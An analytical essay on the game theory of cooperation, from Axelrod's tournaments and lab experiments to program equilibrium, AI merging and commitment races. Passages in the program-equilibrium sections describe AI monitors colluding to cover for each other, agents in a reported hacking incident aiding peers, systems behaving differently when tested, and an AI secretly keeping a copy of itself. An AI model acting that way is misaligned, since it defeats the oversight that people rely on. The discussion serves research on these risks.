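Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to write computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran each against all the others. The first tournament had 14 entrants and a fixed number of rounds. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. A second tournament had 62 entries, some from readers of personal computer magazines. This time, play continued after each round with probability 0.99654, which gave a match an even chance of lasting more than 200 rounds. Tit for tat won again, even though some entrants had designed their programs to beat it.

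Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never cheats first and never cheats more often than its opponent does. It won by earning steady cooperation from many different programs, while the more aggressive entries lowered each other's scores.

Later work made the result look less general. Axelrod found that *tit for two tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone did submit it to the second, where other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate and it did much worse than tit for tat. So the best strategy depends on who else is playing. The second tournament also made cooperation unusually easy. With a future that long and the payoffs used here, the trust threshold would be about a third of one per cent.

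A tournament is also poor evidence of how agents usually behave, because the strategies that perform best need not be the ones people use (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

### What people do in the laboratory

In the first experiments on games with no known end, in 1978, repetition seemed to matter little. When the chance of another round rose from about 10% to about 90%, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. But those subjects played just one repeated game under each condition. In later experiments, people had a chance to learn because they played many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time.

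Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers of this later kind, with 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. They compared games in which the discount factor was too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with games in which it was high enough. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round.

| | Below the grim trigger threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 34% | 51% |
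| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

When cooperation was not an equilibrium, people started out fairly cooperative but cooperated less as they gained experience. When it was an equilibrium, about half cooperated, and experience barely changed the average. But results varied widely among these games. Where the trust threshold was 50% or less, 63% of people cooperated by the fifteenth game. Where it was above 50%, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

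One of the least cooperative games had a discount factor of 0.75, well above the grim trigger threshold of one half. On the scale used here, its payoffs were 3, 2 and 1 as before, but the betrayed cooperator got −7 instead of 0. A player in that game should cooperate only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too. The grim trigger condition doesn't account for what a player loses when its trust is misplaced. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation rates are high only when conditions strongly favour cooperation, and they criticise economists for assuming that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

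Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, used exactly the payoffs of this section, multiplied by ten and paid in cents, with a 90% chance of another round. In groups of 14, some people kept the same partner throughout each repeated game and others got a random, anonymous partner every round. Both kinds of group behaved alike at the very start, with 48% and 43% cooperating. After that they moved apart:

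| | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 46% | 63% |
| New partner every round | 11% | 5% |

A shortage of willing cooperators didn't cause the collapse under random pairing. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked people how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Two thirds named a number, and the rest said they would never cooperate. With random partners, cooperation in these groups still fell to about 3%.

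In theory, the random groups could still have cooperated through the spreading punishment that Kandori and Ellison described, but nobody managed to establish it. Showing each player what the new partner had done in the previous round helped only slightly, and cooperation averaged 17%. A single past move doesn't show whether the partner was cheating or punishing a cheat, so shunning evidently needs better information.

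Even with a fixed partner and a trust threshold of only 11%, more than a third of choices late in the session were defections. Some of these were probably errors rather than signs of distrust. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer that they knew used grim trigger, so they didn't have to guess its strategy. Given the payoffs, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round was above 50% and to defect in every round if it was below.

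Among university students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when the chance of another round was 10% to 76% when it was 70%. But only 1–3% of subjects in each of three groups followed the right policy throughout. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points against that opponent. People who scored higher on a reasoning test earned more and made this mistake less often. If that pattern extends to more capable agents, they should cooperate more reliably than these students when another round is likely, and defect more reliably when it is unlikely.

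Most people in these experiments follow simple rules. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate in their survey that, in one game with payoffs equivalent to those used here and a discount factor of 0.75, 40% of people used tit for tat, 21% used grim trigger, 30% always defected, and the rest used a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. The 61% of players who used tit for tat or grim trigger were ready to cooperate with anyone who did the same, well above the trust threshold of 33% at that discount factor. Cooperating was therefore the right choice for a selfish player in that group, though nearly a third of the players always defected.

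### Villages and cartels

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that have cooperated for centuries to share pastures, forests or irrigation water without a private owner or central government running them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who break it and keeps half of each fine.

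Ostrom found that arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to last where it was clear who belonged, where the users or people answerable to them did the monitoring, and where penalties started small and grew for repeat offenders. Grim trigger, by contrast, ends cooperation permanently after a single defection. She also describes communities that failed to organise and ruined the resource they shared.

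Cartels are a harder test than villages, where people know each other and may cooperate partly out of loyalty or shame. A cartel is an agreement between competing firms to keep prices high, and each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Where cartels are illegal, courts won't enforce the agreement and the authorities try to break it up.

Many cartels still last for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average. Few last close to the average, because the distribution has two peaks, with some cartels falling apart early and others lasting much longer. Other estimates are somewhat higher, and *Evaluating Leniency* (Zhou) cites an average of eight years for international cartels of the 1990s.

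These figures come almost entirely from cartels that were caught. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates are that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. The undetected majority could include the best-run cartels, which would make the averages too low, but it could equally include many that collapsed before anyone noticed them.

Discounting affects cartels much as the theory predicts. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that changes in individual firms' discount rates significantly affected how long a cartel lasted, while market interest rates did not. A cartel therefore has reason to worry when a member suddenly needs money.

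Their results on punishment fit the theory less well. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up on their own, and cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that retaliation restores cooperation once cheating has begun. It doesn't refute the theory, though, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out, and a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish.

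The villages and the cartels both relied on arrangements that supported cooperation. Törbel had its official, and 79% of the cartels in the 2011 sample exchanged sales figures so that members could check on each other. Both cases show that agents can build such arrangements themselves, without the ruler Hobbes thought they needed, and the cartels did so against the wishes of their governments.

### When the end is in sight

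Everything so far assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose instead that A and B know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both skip the tests. In round 99 both know that they will skip in round 100 whatever happens now, so they skip then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first. Two rational players end up with 100 points each when they could have had 200 each.

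But people often cooperate for much of such a game and stop near the end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that how much they cooperate at the start depends on the payoffs and the length of the game. Neither would affect their initial cooperation if they reasoned backwards from the last round.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can make cooperation rational even when both players know the number of rounds. In their main model, A is an ordinary selfish player, but B thinks there is a small probability *q* that A can only play tit for tat.

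A has a reputation to lose. If A ever departs from tit for tat, B learns that A is not a tit-for-tat player, and by backward induction both then defect for the rest of the game.

B can cooperate until A first defects, and then defect for good. If A is a tit for tat player, this earns B one point more per round than mutual defection would. If not, B loses at most one point before it stops cooperating. With 100 rounds left and a 10% chance (*q*) that A is a tit for tat player, B can expect at least 9 points more than from mutual defection. A can share in this gain by playing tit for tat, since a tit for tat player never finishes more than 3 points behind its opponent.

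Kreps and colleagues use these facts to prove that a selfish A plays exactly like tit for tat as long as enough rounds remain. With the payoffs used here, that means more than 8/*q* + 2 rounds, or 82 at *q* = 10%. Unless the players are in an equilibrium that they could both improve on, neither defects while more than 83 rounds remain, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate for at least the first 917. At *q* = 1%, cooperation is guaranteed for only the first 197 rounds. These are worst cases, and Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

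Cooperation can continue even if B knows that A is selfish. As long as A isn't sure that B knows, A keeps pretending otherwise, and B plays along because it profits too.

But only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. If B instead thinks A might enjoy mutual cooperation, as a stag hunter does, long cooperation is possible only if A has the same doubt about B, and even then constant defection remains an equilibrium. Suspecting that the other player always defects doesn't help, and in large anonymous groups that suspicion destroys cooperation. Uncertainty about other agents can therefore support or undermine cooperation, depending on whether they might be better or worse than selfish agents.

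In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model by telling people how likely they were to be facing a tit for tat program instead of a person. People cooperated more when the program was more likely, as the model predicts.

Uncertainty about the length of the game can also sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The backward argument against cooperation is correct, but it requires a degree of certainty that real rivals seldom have. It becomes a serious threat to cooperation again if they can see a decisive final round coming.

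### Mistakes and forgiveness

Companies make mistakes and misread each other, and grim trigger handles this badly. If each player accidentally defects in one round out of 100, two players using grim trigger have about an even chance of permanently ending cooperation within 35 rounds.

Tit for tat does little better. If A defects once by mistake, B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defections until another mistake interrupts them. That second mistake may restore cooperation, or it may lock them into mutual defection. Over a long enough game, however rare the mistakes are, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 1.5 points a round, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin.

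The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. *Generous tit for tat* cooperates after a cooperative move and also after a fixed share of defections. If it forgives one defection in three, a quarrel that starts with a mistake leads to only two further defections on average. A player that always defects against it earns 1 point per round plus twice the share forgiven, or 1.67 here, which is less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. With these payoffs, a patient player can safely forgive up to half of all defections.

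People seem to learn this without instruction. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a computer reversed one in eight of the moves that players chose. Players could see what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated 49–61% of the time, compared with 32% where it couldn't. (The game equivalent to the one used here came in at 49%.)

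In games with errors, 63–77% of players cooperated again in the round after a partner's first defection, compared with only 13–42% in comparable games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium.

In the game with the largest gains from cooperation, moderate error did not measurably reduce cooperation. People cooperated 78% of the time with no errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

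Forgiveness leaves an agent open to exploitation, because a cheat can pass off its defections as mistakes. Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects said they had tried this, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. A player that defects every other round against tit for two tats never triggers retaliation, and averages 2.5 points a round. Its partner averages 1, the same as if neither had ever cooperated. How much an agent can safely forgive therefore depends on how well it can tell an accident from a cheat.

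## The case that advanced agents can bind themselves to cooperate

Self-interest sustains cooperation between agents that expect to meet again and can soon see what the other did. Advanced software agents might be able to cooperate without either condition. A program's code determines what it does, and another agent could in principle read that code or run a copy and watch it, whereas a company cannot show a rival its intentions. Two AI systems could also hand over everything they control to one successor that pursues both their goals. If any of these methods works, agents that distrust each other completely could cooperate in a game they play only once.

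### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in 2004. Companies A and B each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code as input, then cooperates (tests) or defects (skips the tests). The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither company could do better by submitting a different one.

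Tennenholtz's program, which later writers nicknamed CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both companies submit it, both test and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Mutual testing is therefore an equilibrium of a one-round game, whatever A and B think of each other.

But CliqueBot is brittle. If B's programmer adds one extra space, the two programs no longer match and both companies get 1. Two companies that wrote their versions independently would almost certainly fail to cooperate, even though both wanted to and had the same idea.

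### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program responds to what the other program will do, however that program is written. FairBot, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

When two FairBots meet, their decisions look circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it possible to prove that both will cooperate.

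1. If a proof of *S* exists, each program will find in it a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so *S* will be true.
2. Anyone can establish step 1 by reading the two programs, so the proof system can establish it too. It can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof of *S* exists.
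4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, and each company gets 2.

B can't gain by switching to another program. If the new program defects against FairBot, no proof of its cooperation exists (assuming that the proof system proves only true statements), so A's FairBot defects and B gets 1. If the new program cooperates, B gets no more than the 2 it already had. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. A real program can't search for a proof forever, but Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

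The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, because by Löb's theorem each can prove that the other will defect, just as two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate.

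When CupodBot plays FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects, so CupodBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this by symmetry in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof one program could find into an equally long proof the other could find. So either both programs find a proof or neither does, and in both cases they act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

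The search for a proof can also fail when both programs would otherwise cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. To prove that this program will cooperate, FairBot may have to prove that the program's own search will find nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof always fits within the length limit. If it doesn't, FairBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

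### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs did this, each would run the other running itself, and neither would finish. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to cooperate immediately with some small probability *ε* and otherwise simulate the other program. With *ε* at 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, each program above it copies that, and both companies end up testing.

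Suppose B submits a program that cooperates with probability *q* instead. A's program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and B's average payoff is

1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*q*.

As long as *ε* is below one half, this is highest when *q* is 1, so B does best by always cooperating. With *ε* at 5%, a program that always defects earns B only 1.1. The table shows what each kind of program earns its owner against four opponents.

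| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | Simulator (*ε* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A reworded copy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The limit of one half is also the discount factor at which grim trigger starts to work, because each further simulation acts as another round. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies a related arrangement, in which agents jointly simulate their situation before acting and can do so again inside the simulation. It proves that this game is exactly equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, for any number of players.

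Program games inherit the main weakness of repeated games, which is that they have too many equilibria. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that programs can sustain almost any outcome that gives both companies more than 1, including lopsided ones in which A exploits B. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* acknowledges that joint simulation could in theory make things worse, but expects it to help in practice, because each player would have to opt in and would do so only if it expected to gain. That is a reasonable answer for joint simulation, but it means that somebody has to add the simulation before cooperation follows.

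### What happened when people and models tried it

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program could read its opponent's code. The code-reading went badly, and the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). A follow-up tournament gave programs a safe, built-in way to simulate each other.

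Language models can now do much of the code reading that those programs could not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

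That is accurate enough to support cooperation in the one-shot game. Suppose two agents each cooperate if they read the other as a cooperator, and each reads correctly with probability *r*. Each averages 1 + *r*. An agent that switched to constant defection would average 3 − 2*r*, because the other would sometimes misread it. Cooperating is better if *r* is above two thirds, and at 84% it averages 1.84, compared with 1.32 for defecting. However, a rival with something to hide would write its strategy to fool a reader, and nobody had done that with those 239 strategies.

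In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and rewrite them nine times after seeing the opponent's submissions. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the population could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive one. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the copies told only to maximise their payoff took over.

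These results support program equilibrium less than they appear to. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, as the models moved to simple variants of tit for tat that worked nearly as well. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repeated play, which doesn't require access to code.

Glass ran a tournament without repetition or code. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player at a time decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it, and a language model makes the decision by applying that player's document to the other's. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, won among the nine strategies. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

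Glass also varied how much a share is worth. At one setting, when each player decides once, the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1 and 0). Conditional cooperators dominated there too, and the strategy that always takes nearly vanished. But Glass chose the nine strategies, and only one of them was a plain defector. Mirror's success also depended on the language model that served as judge. When two copies of Mirror meet, sharing and taking fit their rule equally well, and the model happened to choose sharing.

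Full access to a rival's code or strategy is a demanding requirement, so Duclaux and colleagues tested how much access is enough for cooperation. They used eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) favor cooperation somewhat more than the usual ones. Each program received a signal that removed a share of its uncertainty about which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if, given that signal, its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

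When programs had to be 80% sure and the signals concerned behaviour, every simulated population cooperated fully once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, but at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. When programs had to be only 50% sure, 14% was enough, and when they had to be certain, only full transparency worked. Real agents can't narrow a rival down to eight known programs, so these percentages don't carry over to them. Still, the pattern suggests that cautious agents need far more openness than less cautious ones, which makes cooperation harder for agents that distrust each other, since they will be cautious.

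Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger because some safety methods have AI systems check one another's work, and two systems that can read each other might agree to cover for each other. They cite reports that agents in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face worked together even when cooperating seemed irrational for each agent, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. The blogger Sean Goedecke interprets the incident differently. He quotes an agent that reasoned that helping a peer did nothing for its own task but might help it later, and he takes this as a sign that current models cooperate only when they expect to benefit. Both interpretations could be true of different agents. But these agents worked inside one company's test, so the incident shows little about how rivals' agents would treat each other.

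### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All of these results assume that a program is what it appears to be, but B could show A a FairBot and run a defector instead. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each company can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies therefore defect.

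Inspection need not be perfect, though. Suppose A's program detects a swap with probability *x*, and defects when it does. B then gets 3 − 2*x* on average by swapping and 2 by staying honest, so B gains nothing by swapping if the chance of detection is at least one half. But inspection has to cover the situations in which B would benefit from cheating. Duclaux and colleagues note that a system can pass every test and still behave differently elsewhere, so tests deter cheating only if the system can't distinguish them from real situations.

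Modern AI systems are also much harder to read than FairBot because they are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe such networks as incomprehensible to other agents, and add that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. Even so, an agent that wants others to trust it can choose a program that is easy to verify. Lin and colleagues therefore have agents act through readable code that language models write and interpret.

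Readable code is reassuring only if nobody can override it. Some processors can sign a record of which program they have loaded, and an outsider can compare that record with the published code. But the outsider has to trust the chip's maker, and the record covers only one machine, whose owner may have thousands of others. If one of the ten AI companies published a program that committed it to running safety tests, the commitment would bind the company only if its staff couldn't train a new system unless the program allowed it.

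### When simulation helps

Even if nobody can understand an agent's inner workings, others may still be able to run it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and find out what it will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble make a $50,000 profit and split it. If Bobble has told the AI to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she declines the offer.

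Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in isolation first. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then never cheat and she would be wasting her money. If she never did it, Bobble would always cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

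If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because Bobble would cheat more if she simulated less often. Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. Above $20,000, simulation would be too expensive to use. At any price, there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble plans to cheat and Alice walks away without checking.

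Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of games like this one, where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. This guarantee does not cover other games. When one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Simulation can hurt both players if they can cooperate only while the simulated player keeps something private. For example, a client might give an AI agent confidential instructions only if nobody else could run a copy of it.

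This kind of simulation doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because, like verification, it leaves the payoffs unchanged. FairBot succeeds where Alice's method would fail because FairBot's code commits it to cooperate with a cooperator, even though defecting would then give it a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, information about a rival can be enough for cooperation, but it is still an equilibrium for both companies to go alone. A company that is certain its rival will go alone has no reason to check.

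All of this requires that the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real game.

### Merging instead of promising

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested a way to avoid checking an existing agent's code. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other side knows. Merging removes some of these problems, but the merged firm's owners then have to control its managers and employees.

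Dai argued that two AI systems could avoid that burden too by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, and transferring all their resources and information to it. Each would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

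In the prisoner's dilemma, a merged AI would choose both companies' actions together. If it gave A's payoff a weight of *w* and B's a weight of 1 − *w*, it would value mutual testing at 2, A alone skipping the tests at 3*w*, and B alone skipping them at 3(1 − *w*). So it would have both companies test as long as *w* was between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, it would have only one company test, and that company would do better by refusing to merge.

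The LessWrong discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* raises several doubts that advanced AIs could bind themselves to cooperate. Its opening post argues that AI systems increasingly seem not to have explicit goals that anyone could average. For such systems, reading each other's code would be like people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Running a copy of another AI to check its behaviour wouldn't solve the problem either, because AIs would find it as hard as people do to contain the copy safely.

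Dai replied in the same discussion that a self-improving AI would probably end up with an explicit statement of its goals, since this would protect it from manipulation and make coordination easier. Dai also said that AIs without such a statement could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. Another participant suggested merging two neural networks by having each score a situation and adding the scores.

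Dai's second answer seems stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting what form AI goals will take. But it assumes that the parties can build a new AI with the values they agreed on and confirm that they have done so. If they couldn't read each other's goals, they might not be able to read the new AI's either, although they could at least design it to be easier to inspect.

Each AI also has to hand over its resources, and one that secretly kept a copy of itself and some computing power could benefit from the merger while remaining free to act against it. Checking the successor's code wouldn't reveal this. Dai himself saw a related problem for minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They may need a trusted third party to confirm the changes, and none exists when only two groups are left.

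Greater intelligence doesn't obviously solve these problems. One argument is that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the gains from coordination and find a way to coordinate. Goedecke replies to this kind of argument that defecting is "a matter of incentives, not intelligence", and that clever people may be more easily persuaded by the logic of defection. The programs above partly support his view. FairBot succeeds because it changes what its rival can gain by defecting, and intelligence helps only if it makes such changes possible.

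### Showing private information

Agents that could prove facts about themselves might also escape Baliga and Sjöström's arms race. In the example where 5% of states always arm, talk kept both states unarmed only 43% of the time. If both states could prove their costs, about 90% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95) would learn that neither state always arms, and staying unarmed would be an equilibrium for all of those pairs.

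People often have good reason to keep facts about themselves secret. A company that proves it is desperate for a deal, for example, will get a worse one. A program could reveal such facts only to another program whose code shows that it will reveal its own and won't exploit what it learns. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove a folk theorem for agents that can do this. Under suitable conditions, these agents can reach agreements that couldn't be changed to benefit everyone, even though each agent started with secrets and they had no mediator.

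### Racing to commit

The power to bind oneself can also serve to threaten. Suppose A and B each want the industry to adopt their own safety standard. Game theorists call a game of this shape Chicken:

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A irrevocably commits to insisting and B sees this in time, B's best reply is to give way, so A gets 3 and B gets 1. Each company therefore wants to commit before the other, and if both commit at about the same time, both get 0. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races Problem*. Agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

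Reading a rival's code can be a weakness. A program that reads its opponent's code and picks the best reply will yield to any program that sticks to its demand whatever its opponent does. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a player gets 2 if it can't simulate its opponent and 1 if it is certain to do so, because the opponent then commits to a move that favors the opponent. In Chicken, a company might prefer a program that never reads its opponent's code, but if both companies reason this way, their programs collide.

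An agent could refuse on principle to give in to anyone who commits early. That discourages bullying, but it leads to conflict when two principled agents disagree about what is fair. Two of Glass's strategies have this problem. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, so that exploiters can't benefit from that generosity. "Chivalry" protects the unconditionally generous by taking from anyone who would take from them. Both strategies share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors, but their rules also require them to punish each other. In Glass's simulations, populations following either rule ended up almost equally well off, so the conflict was over a small difference in outcomes.

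### Making collisions cheaper

Agents that can't agree on who should give way may still be able to agree to make a collision less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that replacing a game of Chicken with a payment of $5 to each player might be better or worse for them, depending on who would have given way. Players don't need to predict this to know that a safe improvement won't leave them worse off.

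Suppose A and B each send an AI agent to settle the dispute over standards. If neither agent can commit first, one equilibrium is for each to insist half the time. Both then insist in a quarter of cases, and each company averages 1.5. The companies would like to agree in advance that if both agents insist, they will use an outside standard worth 1 to each, instead of fighting and getting 0.

If the companies tell their agents that a collision is now worth 1, the plan backfires. Insisting then brings an agent at least as much as giving way whatever the other agent does, and more if the other might give way, so both agents always insist and each company gets 1. The companies must instead instruct their agents to bargain as if a collision were still worth 0. The agents then collide as often as before, but each company gets 1 from a collision instead of 0, so the average rises from 1.5 to 1.75.

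The guarantee depends on agents playing two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as an assumption. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) reaches a similar result through "renegotiation". Each program computes the default outcome, and if it is wasteful, they switch to one that is better for both.

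Safe improvements address part of Kokotajlo's worry. Even an agent that commits in a hurry can add a clause that makes a collision less harmful, provided the other agent has a matching one, and it doesn't have to give up any of its demands. The companies still have to check each other's instructions. If A secretly told its agent that a collision was worth 1, the agent would insist every time. Against an agent that still insisted half the time, A would average 2, and B's average would fall to 1. The companies also have to agree on the fallback, which is another chance to bargain over who gets more. If A commits first, it still gets 3 and B gets 1, so there is still a reason to race.

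## The case that the rules of interaction decide the outcome

Researchers in cooperative AI put more weight on the rules under which agents interact than on properties of the agents themselves, such as fear, patience and the power to make binding commitments. The rules include who interacts with whom, what each agent can see of the others, and which agreements somebody will enforce. These researchers expect the same agents, with the same goals, to cooperate under some rules and defect under others. If they are right, whoever designs the rules is choosing whether the agents cooperate.

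A rule for settling disputes can leave two countries better off without making either less greedy. Suppose both want a territory worth 10, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would do 3 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to each on average. In an example from Clifton's agenda, the countries instead let a war simulator that both trust award the territory. Each still has an even chance of getting it but avoids the damage, so the average rises to 5. Clifton infers that when rational agents fight, the most likely reasons are that they can't commit to a settlement or are hiding how strong they are.

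Legal systems already determine which commitments people can make. A trader can sign an enforceable promise to deliver goods, but the law typically won't let him arrange to be jailed if he fails to carry out a threat. Clifton asks how different society would be if people could commit to anything. The commitment races Kokotajlo describes are one possible answer.

### Good intentions and a bad equilibrium

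Some rules produce a bad outcome even among agents that want nearly the same thing. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each supply half of a service, which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 and receives a payoff equal to the quality of the whole service. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4, which the two split if they chose the same quality.

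If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner falls from 9 to 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, where it gets 5 + 4 = 9. The same reasoning leads both down to 0, where each gets 2. This is the only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up there. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part of the total without changing the result.

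So it isn't enough to build agents that want almost exactly what their users want. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can serve different people faithfully and still come into conflict, because those people's interests diverge. They call it "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "miscoordination" when agents fail to cooperate even though they share a goal. Distrust mainly matters for conflict, since agents that share a goal have little reason to cheat each other. Hammond and colleagues also list collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete.

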